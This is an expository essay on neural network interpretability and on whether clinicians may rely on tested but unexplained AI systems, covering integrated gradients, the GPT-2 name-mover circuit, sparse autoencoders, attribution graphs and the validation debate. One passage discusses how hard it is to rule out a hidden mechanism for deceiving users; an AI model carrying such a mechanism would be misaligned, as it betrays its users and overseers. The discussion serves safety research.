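The formula stays within 0.02 of the network's score for shadows 8 to 12 mm wide. At 20 mm, the formula gives an impossible score, while the network's score has dropped, perhaps because a shadow that wide looks like the edge of the heart. The formula predicts well how the score would change if this patient's shadow were a little smaller, but a doctor should not apply it to other patients.

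A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs it covers and has a baseline to compare it with. Suppose the formula leads to the same decision as the network for 760 of the 1,000 test X-rays, a fidelity of 76%. A program that never flagged anyone would agree with the network on 820 of them, a fidelity of 82%, without explaining anything about how the network decides.

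Even perfect agreement does not show that a stand-in works for the same reasons as the network. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier that identified wolves by the snow in the background of photographs. If every wolf in a test set stood in snow and no husky did, a stand-in that looked at ears and muzzles could match this classifier on every photograph. Someone would have to test both on a photograph of a husky in snow to discover the difference.

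### Why a complete sum is not a complete explanation

Local stand-ins can also miss an important cause because they reflect only the effects of small changes. For example, a function might equal x until x reaches 1 and stay at 1 after that. At x = 2, changing x slightly makes no difference, so a stand-in fitted to nearby values would give x no importance, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposes integrated gradients, which avoids this problem.

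The method compares the input with a baseline that represents the absence of a signal, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in small, equal steps, and at each step it measures how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. For part i, the attribution is

attribution_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the way

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline and F is the network's output. In the example above, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This is the whole change in the output.

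Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness*. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline:

sum of attributions = F(x) − F(x′)

If the network gives the patient's X-ray a score of 0.70 and a black image a score of 0.05, the attributions of all the pixels add up to the difference, 0.65. The lower left lung might receive 0.50, the outline of the heart 0.10 and everything else 0.05. A theorem of calculus guarantees that the attributions add up this way for practically any network, even an untrained one. Completeness in this sense therefore does not measure how much anyone has learned about the network.

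Two methods can also divide the same total differently among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight path between them, the first input is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients attributes 1 to it and 0 to the second. Another method, from the economics of cost sharing, switches the inputs from their baseline values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. Whichever input changes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each receives ½. Both sets of attributions are complete because they sum to 1, the full change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

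They chose the straight path because, among methods that follow a single path, it is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the claims that the method is unique, and they propose other sets of conditions that single it out. This may settle which method satisfies which conditions, but a doctor still has to decide whether those conditions matter for the patient's question.

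The choice of baseline also affects the result. A pixel that is black in both the X-ray and the baseline has a difference x_i − x′_i of zero, so it receives zero attribution even if the network responded to its darkness. Large attributions can also cancel out when they are summed. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades eye disease, the edges of the damaged spots in the retina received positive attributions and their interiors negative ones. The total for such a spot could be near zero even though the network depended heavily on it.

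Attributions are hard to check by experiment. A researcher can blank out the pixels with the highest attributions and see whether the score falls, but it might fall only because the altered image is unlike any the network was trained on. Attributions can still reveal faults. In a network that predicts the effects of chemicals, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw in the architecture. But they acknowledge that their method does not address how inputs interact or what logic the network uses.

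### A circuit in GPT-2

To learn about that logic, researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the parts of a network and how they work together. A circuit is a set of parts that performs a particular task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to finish prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

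The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that move information from one token to another. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that works in roughly three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this information to steer a third group away from "John", and that group copies the remaining name to the output.

The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities. Over many sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by an average of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output for similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removed information about which name appeared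 twice but kept general information, such as that a name should come next.

The first criterion was *faithfulness*, meaning that the circuit alone should perform about as well as the whole model. The difference between the two names' scores was 0.46 smaller for the circuit than for the full model, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance.

This does not show that the circuit contains everything the model uses. If a hospital has a backup generator, a diagram that shows only the mains supply explains why the lights are on, but someone relying on it would wrongly expect them to go out in a power cut. GPT-2 has similar backups. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

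They therefore introduced a second criterion, which they call *completeness*. If C is the circuit, M is the model, K is any set of heads in the circuit and F is the average logit difference, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of K. In other words, the circuit and the model should react in the same way to the same damage. This is closer to the what-if questions by which Hitchcock and Woodward judge explanations than a single comparison of outputs is.

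With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, so the researchers could test only some. The gap was small when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads with the same role. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. For those sets, the circuit represented the model very poorly. The faithfulness score is also 87%, but this is a coincidence.

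The third criterion, *minimality*, excludes unnecessary parts. For every head, Wang and colleagues found some situation in which removing it changed the result by at least 1% of the original difference.

Faithfulness alone is not enough to judge a circuit. A simpler circuit left out the backup heads and some heads that reduce the model's preference for the right answer, yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, which made it more faithful than the more detailed circuit. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, although the search for worst cases found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

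The account also led to the correct prediction that the model would make more mistakes if both names appeared twice, since the circuit depends on detecting the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of the name that was already repeated had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do in them.

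The 87% also depends on unexplained parts of the model. Besides attention heads, GPT-2 has layers of neurons, or MLPs, which process the information at each token, and the researchers left all of these in place. When they disabled every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task. Their circuit therefore explains how certain heads contribute when the MLPs are intact.

Researchers still use this task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the model's accuracy as 79.7%, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The first figure is presumably lower because it also counts any other word as a mistake, while Wang and colleagues compared only the two names. There are also now faster ways to find the important parts of a model. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues,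 2026) estimates which part of a given size can approximate a model's full output. This narrows down where the computation happens, but someone still has to work out what that part computes.

### How much of a layer an autoencoder recovers

Circuits made of whole attention heads are coarse, because one head can play many unrelated roles. Researchers have therefore tried to divide a layer's activations, the numbers it passes on, into smaller meaningful pieces called features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to do this. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large collection:

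activations ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each d is the pattern of one feature, each z is the strength of that feature, and b is a fixed starting point. The OpenAI autoencoder described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A researcher can then read the texts in which a feature is strong and try to say what it stands for, such as a kind of warning or a word at the end of a certain phrase.

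The sum never matches the activations exactly. To find out how much the mismatch matters, researchers replace a layer's activations with the reconstruction and let the rest of the model continue. They then compare the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, with the loss when they set the activations to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with layer removed − loss with layer reconstructed) / (loss with layer removed − loss with layer intact)

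Suppose a language model has a loss of 3.0 when intact, 8.0 with the layer removed and 3.5 with the layer reconstructed. The autoencoder has recovered (8.0 − 3.5) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 4.5 / 5.0, or 90%.

This score is high partly because removing the layer raises the loss so much. If removal had raised it to 13.0, the same reconstruction would have scored (13.0 − 3.5) / (13.0 − 3.0) = 95% without being any better. At a loss of 8.0, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of only 0.03%, so even a very crude reconstruction would look good by comparison.

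The remaining 0.5 can be important. Raising the loss from 3.0 to 3.5 lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 5% to 3%. The loss may also rise much more than this on some tokens. If it rises by 5 on one token in ten and stays the same on the others, the average rises by only 0.5, and the affected tokens might be the answers to difficult questions.

Gao and colleagues proposed a more demanding measure, the computing power needed to train a model to the same loss as the model with the reconstructed layer. An autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of the loss when put into GPT-4, but GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Further training reduces the loss by smaller and smaller amounts, so a small increase in loss can cancel the benefit of a great deal of training. In the example above, if a tenth of the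 computing power would have given a loss of 3.5, the reconstruction would undo the benefit of the other nine-tenths.

This comparison shows that the missing 1.8% was not negligible. It does not mean that the autoencoder explains 10% of GPT-4, because a smaller model and a damaged larger one may have the same average loss and still fail at different tasks.

Even a perfect reconstruction may explain nothing. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct every list of activations by giving each one its own feature. It would recover 100% of the loss but be no easier to understand than the original.

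The researcher's description of a feature can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "active on the word stop" received a high score. The description covered every case in which the feature was active, and the score gave too little weight to the many cases in which "stop" appeared but the feature was inactive.

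### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes a model's state at one layer. To trace the steps from a prompt to an output, researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. The researchers first train a more readable replacement for the model's MLPs. Its features resemble an autoencoder's but imitate what the MLPs compute. The researchers call it a *cross-layer transcoder* because a feature can read the activations at one layer and contribute to the results of every later MLP.

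The replacement is far from perfect. With it, an 18-layer research model produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy prompts, the researchers chose ones that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, they used 30 million features, and the average reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

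To analyse one prompt, the researchers add an "error node" at each point, equal to the difference between the original model and the replacement. They also keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error nodes supply whatever was missing. The researchers then draw a graph with arrows from one feature to the next, each weighted by the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second. Finally, they remove the least influential parts of the graph, which typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the amount of behaviour explained by 20%.

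*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model's activations and added features for California, the model output "Sacramento". This experiment is much stronger evidence for the explanation than the graph alone, because it tests what the original model does.

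Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of readable features. Their *replacement score* measures how much of the prompt's influence on the output passes entirely through features. Their *completeness score* gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes other than error nodes. Suppose the output receives 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature receives 80% of its input from the prompt and 20% from another error node. The completeness score is 0.80, since 80% of each node's input is accounted for. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because only that share of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt.

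A representative graph of the 18-layer model had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With an older kind of transcoder, whose features affect only one layer, the completeness score was 0.78 but the replacement score was only 0.37. The paths in that graph are longer, so error nodes can interrupt them at more points.

Shorter paths may make a graph less accurate, though. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the older transcoder produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into one. If the original model really strengthens its representation of Copenhagen step by step, the newer graph leaves this out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a replacement can reproduce a model's activations without using the same mechanism. When they altered features in both the original and the replacement, the effects were fairly similar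 in the next layer but increasingly diverged after that.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement of the graphs' usefulness, so it is compatible with a completeness score of 0.80. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some gaps in the graphs are easy to identify. Since the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs do not explain why the model moved information from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had recognised that option as correct. In another case, a user asked for a harmful program in scrambled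 spelling and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

A graph also normally leaves out inactive features, which are sometimes needed to explain the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invented an answer instead of declining, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Comparing a prompt about a famous person with one about an unknown person can reveal this.

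### Whether single neurons are understandable

Researchers developed autoencoders and transcoders largely because they believed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. They reasoned that a model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons. But if single neurons were easy to understand, researchers could explain the original network using its own parts. Such an explanation has no reconstruction error and does not rely on a replacement that may work differently from the network.

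The share of a model's neurons that count as easy to understand depends partly on the definition. In many language models, a neuron's output can be negative. Suppose a neuron gives positive outputs for French text and negative outputs for dates. If a researcher considers positive and negative outputs separately, each has one main meaning, but under a stricter rule that considers them together, the neuron is a mixture. A researcher who finds that 90% of neurons are easy to understand using the first rule might therefore find a lower percentage using the second.

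The count could also depend on whether the researcher looks at one text or many. A neuron might help represent French in one text and dates in another, but never both at once. A researcher who analyses a single prompt could then give the neuron a clear role, although no single label would fit it across all texts.

Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder features with neurons whose weaker activations they had set to zero. The features did better on every measure, including two interpretability measures that relied on language models. The researchers add that graphs built from neurons can still give useful insights.

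Someone who knew the main job of 90% of a model's neurons would not understand 90% of how the model works. They might not know how the neurons work together, and the attention heads would still need an explanation. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, expects that no single method will be enough. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly tractable and suggests other methods for attention and for the activations that pass between layers.

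### Whether full understanding is a sensible aim

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes the field's promise as understanding "precisely how neural networks process information and why they produce specific outputs". Some evidence suggests that this is out of reach, at least in a form a person could use. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error. Lindsey and colleagues write that the mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku can apparently be described faithfully only with an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". A developer with that graph might be little better off than one with a complete record of the network's multiplications.

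An optimist can reply that a good description does not have to list everything at one level, just as chemists describe reactions without following every electron. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features computes the approximate size of the answer, while another computes that it ends in 5. This description summarises many connections and helps predict what kinds of mistake the model would make if either set failed. It remains uncertain how much of a large model can be summarised this way, since researchers tend to publish the cases in which they succeeded.

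Whether anyone needs full understanding depends on the question. Knowing about the Texas features may be enough to explain why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". Craver and Kaplan defend this kind of completeness, which is relative to a given contrast. To show that a model contains no hidden mechanism for deceiving its users, researchers would have to explain nearly all of the model, because the mechanism could be in the part they had not explained.

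Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that a method would find it 25% of the time if it were there. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.075 / 0.975, or about 7.7%. If a method that would find the mechanism 99% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise think that their attribution graphs may catch some problems, but that failing to find one is only very modest evidence of safety.

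### Whether approximate explanations must be wrong

Most explanations that a doctor or patient might receive are far simpler than an attribution graph, and some critics reject them for that reason. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that post hoc explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful explanation "would equal the original model" and nobody would need the original (quoted in Hatherley and colleagues).

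This is a strong argument against treating a simple stand-in as a full account of a network. If the stand-in always gave the same output as the network, the hospital could use it instead. If it does not, it is wrong about some patients, though it may still be right about the patient in question. For example, the formula for the width of the shadow is wrong at 20 mm but very accurate between 8 and 12 mm.

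An explanation can also state a fact about the network without imitating it. If an engineer removes the shadow and the score falls from 0.70 to 0.20, a report of that result is true of the network itself. The report is incomplete, and no hospital could use it to diagnose anyone, but Rudin's argument gives no reason to think it false, because her argument applies to approximations presented as the way the network reached its output.

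Heat maps raise another problem, which Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues called the *interpretability gap* in 2021. A heat map shows which area of an image mattered most, but not what about that area mattered. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) explains that clinicians have to fill in the rest themselves and are likely to assume the model relied on whatever they find important. If the lower left lung is red on the map, a radiologist may think the network responded to the shape of the shadow. But the map could also be accurate if the network responded to a fine texture from the hospital's scanner, and the radiologist would then be wrong.

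Holm suggests that adding a written description of the relevant features could narrow the gap. This would help only if the description were true of the network. A language model could write a convincing sentence about the shape of the shadow whether or not the classifier had used it. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. An engineer could test the description by changing the shape and the texture one at a time.

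Defenders of approximate explanations point out that science relies on models that are not literally true. Holm's example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas:

PV = nRT

where R is a constant. The usual derivation assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false of every real gas. Yet the law correctly predicts that halving the volume of air at a fixed temperature will roughly double its pressure, and it helps people understand why. Holm concludes that a simplified model of a network could also explain it if it let people draw correct conclusions about causes for some purpose. Hatherley and colleagues make a similar argument and quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who holds that idealisations contribute to scientific understanding despite being false representations.

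The comparison shows that a partly false explanation can still help, but not that existing explanations of neural networks are as good as the ideal gas law. Chemists know that the law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and when a gas is close to turning into a liquid, and they know why. The molecules are then close enough for their size and attraction to matter. A doctor who receives a heat map usually doesn't know when it will be inaccurate or why. Holm accepts that the real challenge is to develop explanations that meet the standards of validated scientific models, and thinks it is too early to assume that nobody will.

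Hatherley and colleagues also note that people rely on the explanations of human experts, which often do not match how the experts reached their judgements. This is a fair objection to demanding perfect fidelity only from machines, but trusting a particular explanation still requires some evidence that it is reliable, as there may be for an experienced radiologist whom colleagues can question. The engineer can collect such evidence for the formula about the shadow by changing the width in many other X-rays and recording where the formula fails. A doctor who knows that the formula holds from 8 to 12 mm can use it within that range and ignore it for a patient whose shadow is 20 mm wide.

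## Whether tested reliability can stand in for an explanation

A hospital may have good test results for an AI system but no reliable explanation of its outputs. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether a doctor may act on such outputs, and Holm formulates two opposing positions:

- On the *Validation View*, a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output if the system has met the standards of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices.
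- On the *Explanation View*, a clinician is justified in using the output only if she is also offered a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system produced it.

The two positions conflict only over systems that are well tested but unexplained, which *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) calls "valid-opaque". Neither position implies that an explanation is enough by itself. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel consider a system unsuitable for high-stakes decisions if people can explain it but have not fully tested it.

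Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications from six years and found neither a consensus in this dispute nor a trend towards one side.

### The argument from existing treatments

The philosopher Alex John London published an influential argument for validation in 2019. It can be set out in four steps:

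1. Doctors are justified in using some treatments although nobody fully understands how they work.
2. What justifies them is evidence from careful tests that the treatments do work.
3. Researchers can test an opaque AI system just as carefully.
4. Doctors can therefore be justified in using an opaque AI system that has passed such tests.

Doctors use some treatments without knowing why they work, such as lithium, which they have long prescribed to stabilise patients' moods. Blackman and Veerapen quote other examples from the literature: paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin, many antidepressants, and gastric bypass surgery for obesity.

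London supports the second step by arguing that the results of rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking out more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that this explanation was wrong and that patients survived just as long after less drastic operations.

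The third step depends on what counts as a careful test. Holm quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi and her colleagues, who think that post hoc explanations can help developers but should not be used to justify individual outputs. They call instead for thorough tests in as many populations as possible, to show that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups do not suffer disproportionately. The developer's test of the X-ray classifier falls far short of this, because it covered two hospitals and compared flags with labels but did not measure whether any patient's health improved.

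London also argues that demanding explanations can harm patients. If a hospital rejects the classifier in favour of a readable list of rules that flags 84 of every 100 ill patients instead of 90, six more of them go undetected. Blackman and Veerapen add that, mathematically, limiting developers to explainable models can lower the accuracy of the best available model or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Cynthia Rudin denies that opaque models are always more accurate in practice.

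This loss of accuracy is an objection to requiring simpler models, but not to the Explanation View as Holm formulates it. A post hoc explanation leaves the network in place, so the network's accuracy stays the same.

### Computational reliabilism

London's argument relies on existing medical practice. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, offers a more general reason to trust opaque processes. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A person who looks out of the window can be justified in believing it is raining without knowing how her eyes work.

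Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this theory to computer simulations and call the result *computational reliabilism*. They start from Humphreys' definition of opacity and interpret the relevant elements of a process as the steps of an argument for its result. A process is opaque to anyone who cannot access and check all of these steps. If trusting a result required checking every step, nobody could trust a large simulation. Durán and Formanek compare this to mathematics, where nobody can check a statement about all the natural numbers one number at a time, but mathematicians can establish that it is true in other ways.

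The grounds for trusting a simulation must therefore come from outside the calculation. Durán and Formanek name four, which could apply to the X-ray classifier as follows:

- Verification and validation: engineers check that the program carries out the intended calculation, and compare its flags with confirmed diagnoses.
- Robustness analysis: they change the brightness of the images slightly and check that the flags stay much the same.
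- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations: the hospital finds out how similar networks have done elsewhere, including the ones that failed.
- Expert knowledge: radiologists judge whether the labels are sound and whether the test images resemble those of real patients.

According to *Beyond transparency* (2025), which covers algorithms in general, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if two conditions hold. The algorithm must be reliable, meaning it produces true outputs most of the time, and people must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of various "reliability indicators". *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) sorts these indicators into three groups: technical robustness, scientific practice (including assessment by experts), and the social processes through which communities come to accept a system.

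People's acceptance of a system is weak evidence that it is reliable unless they have tested it or know that others have. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model, but it was much less accurate at the University of Michigan than Epic had reported.

"True most of the time" is also too vague a standard. At the screening clinic, where one person in 100 is ill, the X-ray classifier correctly classifies about 90% of the people it examines, yet only 8% of those it flags have the disease. A doctor who believes a flag is both reading the classifier's output, a process that usually leads to true beliefs, and reading a flag at a screening clinic, which usually leads to false ones. To know whether the belief is justified, a reliabilist has to say which process counts. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. For a flagged patient, the sensible choice is usually the most specific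 process for which there are enough test results.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Test results for drugs usually carry over to new places better than test results for AI systems. Human bodies are much alike, so a drug that lowers blood pressure in one city will probably do so in the next. The drug's mechanism is stable even if nobody knows what it is. The X-ray classifier's success also depends on the scanner, and its detection rate was only 60% at the third hospital. A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen describes a real network for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand.

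The difference is one of degree, since patients in ordinary clinics are often older or sicker than those in drug trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that poor results in new places reflect the quality of the model and its training data, which people can judge from a transparent record of its development. They add that a model can give a sensible-looking explanation and still be wrong. This is a good reply to the claim that explanations would solve the problem, since the third hospital could not have learned its detection rate from an explanation of a single output. But their reply also means that approving an AI system once for all hospitals, as regulators approve a drug, is not enough.

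Software can also change after approval. A pill will have the same ingredients next year, but a developer can retrain a network and send hospitals the new weights overnight. When Zech and colleagues changed only the order of the training images, average accuracy hardly changed but the predictions for individual patients did. A trial of one version therefore doesn't test the next. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel want the law to require validation before and after a system goes into use, with independent bodies to evaluate high-risk systems. They leave open how far anyone can assess the validity of a system that keeps changing.

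Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, whereas most tests of AI measure only whether outputs are correct. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a case where this difference mattered. Researchers in Copenhagen trained a network to recognise cardiac arrest from emergency calls. On recorded calls, it detected more cases than the human dispatchers and detected them faster, but with slightly lower specificity. The researchers then ran a randomised trial in which the network analysed live calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cases. Dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who worked without them.

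Hildt thinks the lack of explanations may have led the dispatchers to ignore the alerts, but no study has investigated their reasons. Poor training or the number of false alarms could also be responsible. It is therefore unclear from the trial whether explanations would have helped. But the trial does show that testing the network alone cannot establish that people will benefit from it, which is why Ghassemi and colleagues ask for evidence about patients' health.

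In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch distinguish opaque networks from blood tests and drugs whose workings a doctor can't explain. A doctor may not know how a blood test works, but some expert does. If nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor can still tell the patient the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in the trial and the size of the effect. They argue that a doctor using an opaque network may have nothing comparable to tell the patient. An output might depend on hundreds of factors that make no sense together, such as education, coffee consumption and holidays in Italy.

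This comparison mixes two kinds of information. Facts about the people in a drug trial correspond to facts about the patients in an AI system's test, which a good model card contains. The factors behind an output correspond to the doctor's reasons for choosing one drug over another. A doctor who prescribes lithium does not know how it works, but she knows why she chose it for this patient. If she follows a network's recommendation, she may not know why that treatment was chosen. The drug analogy therefore supports using opaque treatments more strongly than it supports following opaque advice about which treatment to use. London would reply that doctors' own decisions are often opaque too, since they rest on experience and association as well as theory.

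### The patient with breast cancer

Bjerring and Busch base their case for explanation on an invented breast cancer patient, Mary. A network trained on the records of millions of patients is more accurate than any human expert. It ranks the treatments for Mary's type of cancer by their chance of success and puts surgery to remove both breasts first, far above chemotherapy and hormone treatment. Mary would strongly prefer hormone treatment. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each option, but no one can say why surgery is so much more likely to succeed.

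Bjerring and Busch think this creates a conflict between two of the doctor's duties. She must follow the most accurate source available, but she must also share information with Mary so that they can deliberate together, and she lacks the information Mary most wants. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that the case is extreme, because they assume that experts cannot even make an informed guess at why the network produced its output.

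Holm concludes from the case that a doctor may sometimes defer to a system simply because it is accurate, but that accuracy alone does not seem to be enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. He adds that no prediction can settle what Mary should do, since that depends partly on what she values.

In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra defends using the network. He argues that Mary needs to know her options, their risks and benefits, and how uncertain these are. Patients can seldom judge whether a doctor's medical reasoning is sound, so hearing it rarely helps them choose. Two common questionnaires for measuring shared decision-making reflect this. They cover the options and their advantages and disadvantages, but not whether the patient understood how the doctor arrived at them. The doctor can give Mary what Mishra calls a "statistical explanation" instead of a medical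 reason. It covers how patients fared after following the network's earlier recommendations, which groups its training data came from, and how well it performs for women like her.

Some patients read up on their disease and question their doctors' reasoning. Mishra suggests that they could learn to question performance figures in the same way. He also considers the objection that people may value information that would not change their decision. A patient may want to know that an operation will leave a scar even if she would have the operation anyway. He therefore allows that opaque systems might harm shared decision-making in ways unrelated to autonomy, and he calls for empirical research.

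Statistics would help Mary. If 80 of 100 similar women were free of cancer ten years after surgery, compared with 70 after hormone treatment, she could weigh the difference against the loss of her breasts. But the network's reason could matter to her choice too. Suppose it ranked hormone treatment low because many women in its data had stopped taking the tablets early. If Mary is sure she would keep taking them, the low ranking may not apply to her, and she could not learn this from the overall figures.

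A similar problem arose with a real model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. Blackman and Veerapen quote critics who objected that the model counted asthma as protective. Patients with asthma did well because hospitals gave them intensive care. London replies that the model correctly predicted the risk under standard treatment. He adds that with fuller data on treatments, even a simple model would have learned how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatic patients without intensive care. But a hospital that used the original predictions to send asthmatic patients home would have removed the care that kept their risk low. A test on past patients would not have revealed this danger, because those patients had received the usual care.

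People who favour validation can answer both cases with better tests. Researchers could report results separately for women who completed the hormone treatment, or run a randomised trial of care guided by the model. But someone first has to think of the right test, and knowing what a model relies on is one way to find it.

### When the doctor and the system disagree

Suppose a radiologist thinks an X-ray looks healthy but the network flags it. Supporters of explanation argue that she cannot settle the disagreement without knowing the network's reasons. One author quoted by Blackman and Veerapen calls her situation "rationally irresolvable".

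Mishra replies that the radiologist can use track records. One approach is to apply Bayes' rule. If she initially puts the chance of disease at 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. In the developer's test, a flag multiplied the odds by 9, which would make them 9 to 4, or about 69%. Mishra objects that this ignores how good the radiologist is, since an excellent and a mediocre radiologist who both started at 20% would end at 69%. The calculation also assumes that the two judgements are independent evidence, although both come from the same image.

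He therefore recommends recording who was right when doctors and the system disagreed. Suppose a radiologist reads the 1,000 test X-rays and gets 140 wrong. The classifier gets 100 wrong, all of which the radiologist also got wrong. A rival network gets only 80 wrong, but the radiologist read 50 of those correctly.

| | X-ray classifier | Rival network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 92% |
| Disagreements with the radiologist | 40 | 160 |
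| Disagreements in which the network was right | 40 (100%) | 110 (69%) |

The rival is more accurate overall, but the radiologist has more reason to defer to the X-ray classifier when it disagrees with her. She could not learn this from sensitivity and specificity alone. Researchers could calculate how often each network is right in such disagreements by comparing the answers from existing tests case by case, without explaining either network.

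If the radiologist disagrees with the rival, she knows from its track record that it is right 69% of the time, but not whether it is right in this case. An explanation might help her tell. If she learned that it had responded to a pacemaker wire, she could reasonably keep her own reading. Those who favor validation doubt that doctors can do this well, and Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which clinicians struggled to distinguish correct AI predictions from incorrect ones.

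### Patients unlike those in the test

Test results are a poor guide to how an AI system will perform on patients who differ from those in the test. Supporters of explanation hope explanations will help doctors recognise such patients. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare her patient with the published description of the training data, just as she would check whether a drug trial included people of her patient's age. Software can also compare a new image with the training images and warn the doctor if it looks unusual.

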